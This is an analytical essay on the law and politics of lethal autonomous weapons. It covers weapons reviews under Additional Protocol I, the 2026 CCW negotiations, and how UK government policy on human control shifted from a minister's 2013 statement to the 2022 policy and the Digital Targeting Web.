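Reviewers normally ask first whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties ban poison gas and blinding lasers. They then apply the general rules. The most important one for autonomous weapons is the ban on indiscriminate weapons.

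The states that drafted the Protocol recorded that a review need only consider a weapon's normal or expected use. Soldiers can misuse almost any weapon, so a review that counted misuse would reject almost all of them. The expected use of an autonomous weapon includes the targets it will look for, where it will look and how long it will stay active. Reviewers might approve a munition for hunting tanks in open country but forbid its use in towns. That condition protects civilians only if commanders know about it and obey it. If the army already expects to fight in towns, it is hard for reviewers to dismiss use there as misuse.

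The Protocol lets each state decide who conducts the review. Some states rely on military lawyers, while others use committees that include doctors and engineers. No outside body checks the result, and one state's finding does not bind any other. States have no duty to publish their reviews and rarely do. Sweden and the United States set up procedures in 1974, before the Protocol existed, but few states followed. Counts up to about 2020 usually found fewer than two dozen states with a known review procedure, although more than 170 had joined the Protocol. Others may hold reviews without announcing them.

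### Weapons that learn and change

Reviewers of an older weapon such as Phalanx can read the criteria its programmers wrote. A program that has learned from examples to recognise tanks contains no such criteria, so reviewers have to rely much more on tests.

Those tests may need to be very large. Suppose a weapon examines n civilian vehicles and attacks none of them. If its true chance of a mistake is f for each vehicle, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

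(1 − f)^n.

If a machine's error rate is f, the chance that it makes no mistakes in n independent trials falls to 5% when f is roughly 3/n. After 300 vehicles without a mistake, the reviewers can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below 1%. In the invented town described earlier, a machine could wrongly flag at most about one civilian in 10,000 if 99% of its flags were to be correct. To show that it met this standard, the reviewers would need it to assess about 30,000 civilians without error, in conditions like those of the town. Simulation could supply that many cases, but the reviewers would then need evidence that the simulation resembled the town.

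Updating a weapon's software can invalidate earlier tests. New training pictures might teach the program to find tanks under netting but also make it more likely to mistake a lorry under a tarpaulin for a tank. An army at war may want a new version every few weeks, while a thorough review could take much longer. If reviewers examine every version, the army loses much of the benefit of adaptable software. If they examine only large changes, somebody has to decide what counts as large, and a small change to the training data can have a big effect on behaviour. The problem is worse if the weapon keeps learning after activation, because nobody will have reviewed the version that attacks.

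States have not agreed on when and how to review modified weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records France listing the legal review of such weapons among the subjects missing from the expert group's new report. The United States also said the group had run out of time to settle the question. Some governments had been working on reviews for years. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes an Australian paper on expert meetings about the legal review of autonomous weapons.

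### British reviews

The UK has one of the better-established procedures. The Ministry of Defence described it in a 2016 booklet, *UK Weapon Reviews*. Military lawyers from all three services do the work at the doctrine centre that wrote the 2011 note on unmanned aircraft, and they give advice at several stages as the Ministry develops or buys a weapon. They ask whether

- a specific treaty prohibits or restricts the weapon;
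- it would cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering;
- soldiers can use it in a way that discriminates between lawful targets and civilians;
- it may cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment;
- current or likely future trends in IHL could affect it.

The Ministry does not publish the finished reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether its lawyers have ever rejected a weapon because of its autonomy.

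These questions are about a particular weapon and its expected use. A British lawyer reviewing a munition for attacking tanks in an empty desert would have to consider its sensors, test results and limits on use. The lawyer could not reject it merely because a minister had said that weapons of its class "will not" comply. If the tests were good and the limits strict, a properly conducted review might well permit a weapon that Burt expected existing law to prevent.

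### Forbidding and preventing

Failing its review does not automatically make a weapon illegal to develop. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether using the weapon would be unlawful, and the Protocol's other rules on weapons mostly prohibit using them. One can reasonably infer that a state cannot in good faith adopt a weapon it could never lawfully use, but the Protocol does not state this rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, expressly forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile chemical weapons.

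This gap came up in the expert group's final week. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explains why he deleted a paragraph that Austria said covered manufacturing. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and the chair thought "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The failure to agree on wording is surprising if existing law plainly prevented the manufacture of unlawful autonomous weapons, as Burt suggested.

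Preventing unlawful weapons also depends on whom the law binds and who checks that they comply. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies to states, not to an armed group that fits a cheap computer to a commercial drone. Several states with advanced weapons programmes, including the United States, Israel and Turkey, have not joined the Protocol. The states that have joined review their own weapons in private. Courts can try people for war crimes after an attack, but by then the weapon has already been built and used.

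Burt told Tessa Munt that the law would prevent anyone from developing LARs. His claim has failed as a prediction about what states would build. Ukraine has since tested drones that chose and killed their own targets, and a Russian drone that probably selected its own target killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, according to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

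If some of these weapons have lawful uses, the law had no reason to stop their development, but Burt was too broad in saying that "they will not" meet the rules of distinction and proportionality. If all of them are unlawful, existing law did not prevent them. Both of his claims can hold only if LARs are defined so narrowly that none of these weapons counts, which conflicts with the definition he accepted in the debate.

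### Why oppose a ban on something already unlawful?

Campaigners pressed the UK government from 2013 on whether existing law was enough to prevent unlawful autonomous weapons. A state that already considers a weapon unlawful gives up nothing by promising never to build it, and gains if its rivals make the same promise.

Russia argued at the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that a ban would be redundant, saying that IHL already applied fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence and that it saw no convincing case for further limits. Redundancy alone is a weak reason to oppose a treaty, since states often write specific rules on matters that general ones arguably cover. A stronger argument is that restating the law can damage it. A badly worded treaty might imply that whatever it leaves out is permitted, or turn a firm duty into a recommendation. The chair's worry about the word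 "should" shows that this risk is real. Careful drafting can reduce it, for instance with a clause stating that existing obligations remain in force.

The redundancy argument also assumes that a new treaty would only repeat IHL. The ICRC wants additions so that the text "does not merely restate the provisions of IHL". It warns that police forces, criminals or terrorists could acquire autonomous weapons designed to attack people. IHL governs only armed conflict. Human rights law applies to policing, and the ICRC thinks such weapons would probably be incompatible with it, because police may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A specific ban would remove that uncertainty before any police force bought such a weapon.

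A second objection is that a ban might prohibit lawful weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told the expert group on 4 September that its description of these weapons depends on what a weapon can do, not what it was designed to do. A ship's gun built to destroy missiles can also shoot down a crewed aircraft, so a ban on everything that fits the description could well include it. Most advocates of a treaty now avoid this problem by proposing to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Burt could not easily have raised this objection, since he had declared LARs unlawful as a class.

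Governments also worry about giving up weapons that might become lawful and useful. Russia told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons already offered large advantages for compliance with IHL. India wanted rules that keep pace with the technology and do not stigmatise it. A permanent ban could prevent an army from using a weapon that was safer for civilians than artillery. But a government that believes such weapons "will not" comply cannot make this argument. The argument is also much weaker against a moratorium like the one Burt refused, because states can lift a moratorium.

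Supporters of a treaty say that a clear rule is easier to enforce than a general standard such as "excessive" harm. An export official can apply a list of banned weapons without predicting how a foreign commander will use them, and a company's engineers can tell what they must not build. Checking whether a foreign army complies would be harder. The only difference between an autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one may be software, which an army can change quickly. Inspectors would probably want to see the code and the training data. Before the expert group adopted its report, Turkey insisted that nothing in it should require states to share either. Compliance with some rules would be easier to check, such as a ban on launching armed drones that have no means of contact with an operator, but inspectors who found a radio on a drone still couldn't tell whether anyone used it.

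The best argument for a treaty is that states disagree about what existing law requires. Austria told the preparatory meeting that states needed legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The United States opposes a binding treaty for now, but it also asked for further work on how existing rules apply to these weapons. In 2024 Australia, Canada, Estonia, Japan and other states proposed draft articles setting out prohibitions based on IHL, so they evidently saw value in spelling out what the law already requires. A treaty would not end every dispute, since states would argue about its wording too. But telling governments to obey IHL does not settle the matter when one believes that setting a weapon's parameters is enough and another believes that somebody must be able to stop it.

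### The expert group's report of September 2026

The expert group adopted its report on 4 September after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, and the chair outlined it to the preparatory meeting the following week. States agreed that IHL applies to lethal autonomous weapons and set out related prohibitions and regulations. They also agreed that control and human judgement are needed to ensure compliance with the law, and described how people exercise them. They listed measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people be able to understand its use and expected effects in different circumstances. The report also covers responsibility and accountability.

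This is more than states had agreed before. The United States, which had long objected to campaigners' language about control, praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance. Italy noted that people may exercise both "directly or indirectly". That wording allows for a commander who sets limits before launch and does not watch the attack.

Shortly before the group adopted the report, Turkey set out a narrow reading of it, joining the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations. In its view, the word "must" reflects only duties that each state already has, so the paragraph on legal reviews requires nothing more of a state outside Additional Protocol I. It did not accept that these formulations were settled customary law. It also said that the references to control and human judgement set no new standard and do not require constant direct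 control. A weapon may, in its view, carry out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. On this reading, the report would hardly restrict a state that was satisfied with its own interpretation of IHL.

Other states thought the group had given up too much. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Panama regretted the lack of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France wanted further work on whether a weapon may change the parameters of its own mission, on technical standards for testing, and on how to put accountability into practice. Human Rights Watch said the report did not fully reflect the group's progress.

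The group did not say whether its text should become a treaty. It recommended that the CCW's review conference endorse the text's elements without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus what the group should do next.

### The review conference of November 2026

Many states came to the conference wanting a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that over 70 states support negotiating on the basis of the group's text, up from 42 in a joint statement a year earlier. During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist described these states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker claim. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee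 chair proposes*, reported that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. The gap between 98 and 163 suggests that voting for the resolution did not commit a state to a treaty.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members could block either plan.

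Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the talks went ahead informally to get around its veto. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the changes in the text over the final two days.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
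| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", with new rules only "where appropriate" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Negotiators announced an agreement on 21 November for the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

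Russia and the United States were the main opponents of a binding mandate, for different reasons. Russia said that existing IHL already governs these weapons and, according to Jurist, also cited an earlier paper on balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised the delegation to agree to any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. These accounts of closed meetings come partly from unnamed diplomats. However, Turkey had stated its opposition on the record in September, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also listed Israel among the opponents.

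Some governments took positions in between. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" without insisting on a binding protocol. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that several supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the talks, called the result "a significant step forward". The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted the result. The Swiss assessment is defensible because states now have a mandate to draft a text, while earlier mandates covered only elements of one. But Russia, the United States or any other member can still prevent that text from becoming binding in 2028.

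Løvold concluded that states serious about legal limits would have to pursue them outside the CCW. South Africa had warned in September that splitting the talks between forums could deepen divisions. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW after CCW members had agreed only on weaker rules. More than 160 states joined the ban, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave it.

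## How the UK position has changed since 2013

When the November 2026 talks ended, two EU diplomats said Britain was among the states that had resisted binding rules. By then the UK government had explained in several different ways what an autonomous weapon is and why Britain would not build one. Most of these explanations included Burt's promise that people would stay in control of British weapons, but his claim that LARs "will not" meet the rules of distinction and proportionality is much harder to find in them.

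### Human control without a definition

In the years after the Commons debate, ministers and diplomats talked mostly about human control. The Ministry of Defence's revised doctrine on drones, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), cites two records of the government's policy, a parliamentary answer of February 2014 and a British statement to the CCW's expert meeting in April 2015. Under that policy, British weapons would always be under human control, and a person would always set the parameters of any automatic mode. Burt had given Paul Flynn much the same answer about ships' guns.

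*The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an April 2016 paper by the campaign group Article 36, criticised the government for promising human control without explaining what would count as control. It also argued that the official idea of an autonomous weapon was so futuristic that the promise not to build one didn't cover weapons already in development. One example was Taranis, an experimental stealth drone funded by the Ministry of Defence and BAE Systems, whose tests included locating and engaging targets. These tests don't show that anyone meant to let Taranis fire without approval, but with a clear definition the government could have explained why it was acceptable.

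Article 36 believed that Britain was the only state to have explicitly ruled out new international law on these weapons. British diplomats argued that weapons reviews would be enough. If they still thought that none of these weapons could meet the rules of distinction and proportionality, every review would have to reject the weapon, so their argument suggests they thought some could pass. The group also pointed out that Britain had taken a similar position early in the talks on incendiary weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Britain later changed its position on mines and cluster munitions and joined the treaties banning them.

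### A weapon that understands orders

The 2017 doctrine kept the Ministry's 2011 distinction between automated machines, which follow rules that people wrote, and autonomous ones, which are "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The Ministry warned its staff that other countries and manufacturers used the words differently. It said the British definitions mattered because they were tied to the UK's policy on autonomous weapons and its interpretation of international law.

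Fully autonomous weapons in this sense did not exist and were unlikely to exist "for many years, if at all", the words Burt had used. Phalanx was only automated. The Ministry also argued that the speed of an incoming attack can make it easier to show that such a gun complies with the law, because no person could respond in time. It noted that the gun's automatic modes are designed only to destroy incoming rockets, within very limited parameters.

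In 2017 the Ministry also shortened the most permissive passage of the 2011 note, which had said that letting a drone fire without consulting a human could be "entirely legal". The new version kept the example of a drone that reports what it finds to a supervisor, but it left out the claim about legality and ended with a human authorising the attack.

It gave mostly practical reasons for avoiding autonomous weapons and did not repeat Burt's verdict. It said commanders and politicians were "highly unlikely" to want them, since such weapons could limit their own decision-making. It also said automated weapons could not make complex decisions because nobody had developed suitable algorithms, which is a technical limit that could disappear.

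The doctrine kept one demanding condition from 2011. On long missions in complex settings, whoever held legal responsibility would have to supervise throughout over a two-way data link, which might not need to be continuous. A commander who only set the parameters before launch would not have met this condition.

Critics concentrated on the definition of autonomy. Article 36 argued in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* that the definition pushed the problem so far into the future that computers could choose target after target without anyone calling them autonomous, because their designers would never claim that they "understand" the operator's intent.

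The definitions also left a gap, because neither properly covers software that learns from examples, the technology behind most of the weapons that worry critics today. Software trained on photographs to recognise tanks, for instance, doesn't understand a commander's intent, so it is not autonomous in the British sense. But it also doesn't follow written rules that someone could read to fully predict its output.

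In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the UK's definition of autonomous weapons "clearly out of step" with those of other governments and wanted it changed within eight months, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*. The committee warned that without an agreed definition Britain could end up "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory", according to Army Technology.

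The Ministry replied, in a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the CCW's expert group had not yet agreed on a definition for Britain to adopt. This was true but did not answer the committee's complaint, because hardly any other states required a weapon to understand its orders, even though they disagreed about details such as the meaning of "select". But in May 2018, about a month after the committee reported, a Ministry paper on how people and machines should work together showed what Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) called "some welcome flexibility". Article 36 attributed this to pressure from campaigners and members of parliament. The Ministry has since withdrawn the 2017 doctrine in favour of a general publication on air power.

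### The policy of June 2022

The government replaced the old definition when it published its Defence AI Strategy. A companion paper, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), sets out the new position in an annex on lethal autonomous weapons. The main requirement is "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The Ministry opposes creating or using weapons without such involvement, and wrote that using them "could not satisfy fundamental principles of International Humanitarian Law".

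The 2022 phrase "could not satisfy" applies to a different group of weapons from the 2013 phrase "will not", though it sounds as firm. Burt had accepted a definition of LARs as weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Ministry's sentence covers only weapons without appropriate human involvement, which the Ministry said could be either real-time supervision or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". Because people set those parameters before activation, a weapon can be a LAR by Burt's definition and still have all the human involvement that the 2022 policy requires.

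The Ministry gave the example of protecting a ship against hypersonic missiles, for which the Navy may need defences that detect a threat and open fire faster than a person could react. It said that insisting on real-time supervision might then be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint". This is reasonable for missiles over the open sea, but the Ministry did not limit the principle to ships, defensive use or uncrewed targets.

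Members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign were pleased that the government had dropped a definition they called "sci-fi-esque" and had accepted that ethics, as well as law, should help decide where to draw the line. They were much less happy with the replacement, objecting in Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”* that context-appropriate involvement "could mean almost anything". The Ministry had not mentioned limits on how long a weapon operates or over what area, or the need for users to understand what will trigger it. It also had not said whether a machine may identify and fire on people, which the ICRC wants states to ban.

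The right amount of human involvement differs from one weapon to the next, which the Ministry would give as its reason for deciding case by case. It could still have listed the factors its officials must consider, as campaigners and the ICRC had done. Instead, it left the decision to a process similar to its weapons reviews, whose results it doesn't publish.

The Ministry's sentence may also be circular. If "context-appropriate" means "enough to comply with the law", the sentence amounts to saying that weapons without enough human involvement to be lawful are unlawful. That is true by definition and rules out no particular weapon. The sentence has content only if the Ministry has an independent test of what is appropriate, and the annex doesn't contain one.

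The Ministry's ethics panel might have challenged it on this. Its members included Richard Moyes of Article 36, who had listed the elements of meaningful human control in 2016. The panel advised on general ethical principles for military AI, but the Ministry recorded that the panel took no part in making the policy on autonomous weapons.

### From what machines cannot do to what people must do

Applying each version of the definition to the same weapons shows the effect of the change. The government has not published its own answers, so those below are inferences from the wording.

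| Weapon | A LAR as Burt accepted the term in 2013? | Autonomous under the 2017 doctrine? | Acceptable under the 2022 policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Yes on the wording, though Burt excluded it | No, automated | Yes |
| Munition that hunts for radars | Yes | No, automated | Probably, if people limit the area and the signatures |
| Drone with learned software, hunting tanks in an empty desert for ten minutes | Yes | No, but not clearly automated either | Probably, if tests support it |
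| Machine told only to "secure the valley" | Yes | Yes, if it understands the order | Almost certainly not |

Burt's verdict against autonomous weapons, read literally, applies to all four. The 2017 definition covers only the last, and the Ministry said no such machine existed. The 2022 policy probably permits the first three under suitable limits.

The reasoning changed along with the definition. In 2013 the UK argued that the law requires an ability to understand context and to judge what things are worth, and that machines will not have this ability. By 2022 the Ministry was arguing that people have a duty to keep responsibility for a weapon and to be involved with it to an appropriate degree. Better software could in principle disprove the first argument but not the second, because even if a weapon never made a mistake, somebody would still have to answer for its use.

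The new argument is in some ways an improvement. It fits the view, shared by the ICRC and the Pentagon, that the law binds people and not weapons. The government also no longer has to explain how a ship's gun can lawfully do what Burt thought no machine could. But the new argument is much less restrictive, because it lets a government build the weapon as long as people are involved, whereas the claim that machines cannot follow the rules is a reason not to build it at all.

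The Ministry said it wanted to achieve safe and responsible results through procedures during a system's design and use, and warned against "early self-imposed limitations" that might be arbitrary and would soon be out of date. Burt's sentence looks very like such a limitation, because he declared a whole class of weapons unlawful before, in his view, anyone had built one.

The UK's case against a treaty also changed. Burt had argued that existing law already prevented the development of LARs. In 2022 the Ministry argued instead that states would struggle to agree on definitions, and that new technology might make a treaty's rules redundant or let states get around them. It preferred to build "norms of use" and to show how different degrees of autonomy could comply with IHL. It also wanted states to agree on the characteristics that would make compliance "inherently impossible", so it still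 held that some weapons are unlawful in themselves, but no longer that every weapon that selects and engages targets on its own is.

### The second Lords committee

A second House of Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, published its report *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023. UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* explains that the committee wanted Parliament to have a larger role in decisions on autonomous weapons and the government to seek "democratic endorsement" for them. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) called the report "hardly radical" because the committee's members came from Britain's political and security establishment. Even so, the committee wanted the government to ensure human control at every stage from design to deployment.

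One expert witness, whose evidence the UK Parliament published, thought the government had made "a good start". The witness was interested in the idea of context-appropriate human involvement and thought other states might adopt it, but that someone needed to work out what it meant.

The committee asked the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, even a provisional one that officials could revise as the technology changed. The government did not, so it went from having a definition that was too narrow to having none. In the Lords debate of April 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024), Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, said that the lack of a definition forced outsiders into "a series of inferential leaps". They understood that the government used NATO's definition of "autonomous", but that definition relies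 on words such as "goals" and "unpredictable" that themselves need explaining.

The UK's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* said that the government was working with allies on norms for military AI, and wanted to ensure that any illegal, unsafe or unethical use was "identified, attributed and held to account". This is a policy for responding to misuse, whereas Burt had told Tessa Munt that the law would stop anyone from developing the weapons.

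The government went further in a 2024 submission to the UN, which the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* quotes. It described fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability, and said "No state should develop or deploy such systems." Before states could put this in a treaty, they would have to agree on how much human involvement is appropriate, and Britain had not settled that for itself.

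The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936* (November 2024) contains the rules for putting the 2022 principles into practice, and it applies to military AI in general. Officials described implementation as a continuing process in which staff would "learn by doing" and avoid accidentally handicapping essential research. In the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), its senior officers for responsible AI assessed how well it was managing this process. If such rules require each team to record what a weapon's user must know and be able to stop, officials could check whether human involvement is context-appropriate. The rules would not revive Burt's verdict, because they cover how to adopt the technology responsibly.

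### More autonomous systems

In 2017 the Ministry wrote that Britain needed "increasing automation, not autonomy", but by 2025 the government was using the word "autonomous" for systems it wanted to buy. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report that the 2026 Defence Investment Plan set aside more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030. Many of these will not be autonomous weapons, since the term also covers unarmed systems, such as a submarine that steers itself and carries only sensors. The change in wording does not by itself mean that the government has changed its view of the law it must follow.

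On 30 June 2025 Markus Campbell-Savours, a Labour MP, asked Luke Pollard, then minister for the armed forces, whether the rules on autonomous weapons were adequate (Hansard, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). Pollard said that complying with IHL was "absolutely essential" as Britain looked to use more weapons with AI. Campbell-Savours then quoted the review's warning that Britain's competitors were unlikely to share its ethical standards, and asked what the government was doing to prevent harm. Pollard promised that Britain would respect the law and the values of its society, and said it was discussing "lethal autonomy" at the UN.

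Burt and Pollard both promised to obey IHL. Burt treated the law as the reason Britain could not develop LARs, while Pollard treated it as a condition that new weapons would have to meet. Pollard did not say that any class of weapon would fail to meet it, and in this exchange he did not mention human control.

### The Digital Targeting Web

The review also committed the government to a "digital targeting web" by 2027, with a first working version in 2026 and more than £1 billion of funding. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a study published by the defence think tank RUSI on 3 November 2026, describes it as a way to connect "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors" across the armed forces. Sensors find possible targets, deciders choose a response, and effectors, such as guns, aircraft and missiles, carry it out. The aim is to do all this fast enough by 2030 to overwhelm an enemy. Luke Pollard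 has said nobody should regard the web as a single platform, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK Digital Targeting Web minimum product due this year* (2026).

In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Ministry slides had described the web as "autonomous by default, human by exception". Whether this contradicts Burt's promise depends largely on which tasks are autonomous. Software can find a tank, confirm its position and recommend the nearest gun without being an autonomous weapon, so long as a person still decides whether to fire. If people also intervened only by exception in the decision to fire, the sensors, software and guns together would select and engage targets without further human intervention. The network would then meet the definition Burt accepted, even though no single device performed every step.

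A briefing by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (2026) describes the web as decision support for human operators. In one hypothetical example, a ship detects drones approaching a British base, and people at a headquarters confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot the drones down. In another, a radar detects a suspected tank, a reconnaissance drone confirms its location, and the system matches it with the best weapon nearby. The second example ends before anyone fires, so it does not show who would give the order.

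The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book* (2026) instructs companies to "Assume automation; prove trust". Companies should design for operations at machine speed, but also make the software explain its outputs and keep records that nobody can alter. Those records would help investigators after a mistaken attack, but would not give an officer more time to prevent one.

Time may become the main problem. Suppose ten officers have to approve 300 targets an hour between them, which gives them two minutes for each target. If the web finds ten times as many targets and the army adds no officers, each decision gets 12 seconds. A person would still approve every attack, but the approval would be a much weaker check. The army could avoid this by adding officers or accepting fewer attacks, though accepting fewer would defeat part of the web's purpose. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military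 Drone and AI Programmes* reports that Project ASGARD, the army's part of the web, is meant to make the army "ten times more lethal".

### Taking people out of the loop

The web mostly concerns choices made before a weapon is fired. In late May 2026 Al Carns, the armed forces minister, discussed the weapons themselves with the Financial Times. He said that there must be "a human in the loop", meaning a person who approves attacks, but that the armed forces also needed to be able to "take the human out of the loop", since Britain's adversaries would not care about keeping one there. He insisted that this was consistent with government policy.

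He had a good case based on the wording of the 2022 policy, which allows control through parameters, so nobody needs to approve each attack. The experts the newspaper consulted thought no specific British commitment explicitly banned removing people from targeting decisions. But one of them, Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, warned that doing so could put existing law on responsibility and civilian protection under significant pressure. The newspaper also reported that some officials wanted human involvement to become optional. That would go beyond the 2022 policy, which allows different forms of human involvement but still requires it.

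Carns was speaking in Latvia, where two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility had accidentally hit a Latvian one on 7 May. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. One theory discussed by the Latvian military was that jamming had disrupted the drones and they had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. If so, the drones attacked a facility in a neutral country even though people had chosen a different target, which is a good argument for geographical limits that a weapon cannot override.

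Carns also said that some British weapons already had a good deal of autonomy, such as missiles that find and hit their own targets after launch. He was describing, as an ordinary part of the British arsenal, something very close to what Burt had said would not comply with the law. Burt had also told the House that Britain had no LARs, but some of these missiles may well have been in service when he spoke, so Britain has not necessarily acquired a new kind of weapon since then.

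Britain has meanwhile begun working more closely with the armies that have the most experience of these weapons. In August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson want the investment to come with mandatory testing and more openness. According to the Financial Times, the government had begun a review in February of the rules on uncrewed and autonomous systems, to make them "fit for the current era of threat".

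Britain's diplomacy was vaguer. On 20 October, between the September and November talks in Geneva, Uma Kumaran answered for the Foreign Office when asked about international cooperation to regulate military AI. Her answer, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), listed a UN resolution that Britain had co-sponsored, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI, and work with NATO. She did not mention the CCW or a treaty on autonomous weapons.

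### A refinement or a retreat

A defender of the government could argue that its policy was always conditional. Burt treated a person's choice of parameters as "the human element" and reserved the right to use technology as it evolved. On this reading, he meant to condemn weapons outside human control, and the Ministry expressed the same idea more carefully in 2022. Britain's continuing statements that it has no fully autonomous weapons and will not develop them support this reading, as does the Ministry's claim that weapons without appropriate human involvement could not satisfy IHL.

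The other account is that the government reached a legal verdict in 2013 and then quietly dropped it. Burt agreed with an MP who had defined LARs as weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention, and who doubted that robots could apply the law at all. He made no exception for LARs operating within suitable parameters set by people. The 2022 policy accepts some weapons that meet the MP's definition and gives a different reason for rejecting the rest.

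Each account is right about a different part of the speech. The government still promises human control, and what the Ministry said about parameters in 2022 is recognisably what Burt told Flynn. "Refined" is a fair description of that part, although the 2017 doctrine's requirement for supervision on long and complex missions has been weakened. The government can no longer hold the legal view in the form Burt gave it, that all weapons which select and engage targets alone will break the law, because it is now planning for some that would do so lawfully.

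It is harder to judge whether officials ever believed the verdict. The 2011 doctrine note had already accepted that an autonomous attack could be legal, and less than three weeks before the debate diplomats had told the Human Rights Council that existing law could "regulate the use" of such weapons. Burt's sentence may therefore have been an unusually strong statement of a policy that was more cautious before and after it. If so, the verdict's disappearance is less surprising, but ministers should still have explained the change to Parliament, because Burt had used the verdict to argue that a moratorium was unnecessary.

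The government does not appear to have given one. When the Ministry listed its earlier statements in 2017, it cited those of 2014 and 2015 but not the speech, and the 2022 policy doesn't mention the speech either. No minister seems to have publicly withdrawn the words "they will not", or to have confirmed that they still describe the government's view of the law. A minister could clear this up by saying whether a weapon that finds and attacks tanks on its own, in an empty desert and within limits a commander has set, can comply with IHL. Burt's answer was no, but Carns's remark about Britain's existing missiles implies that the answer is now yes.
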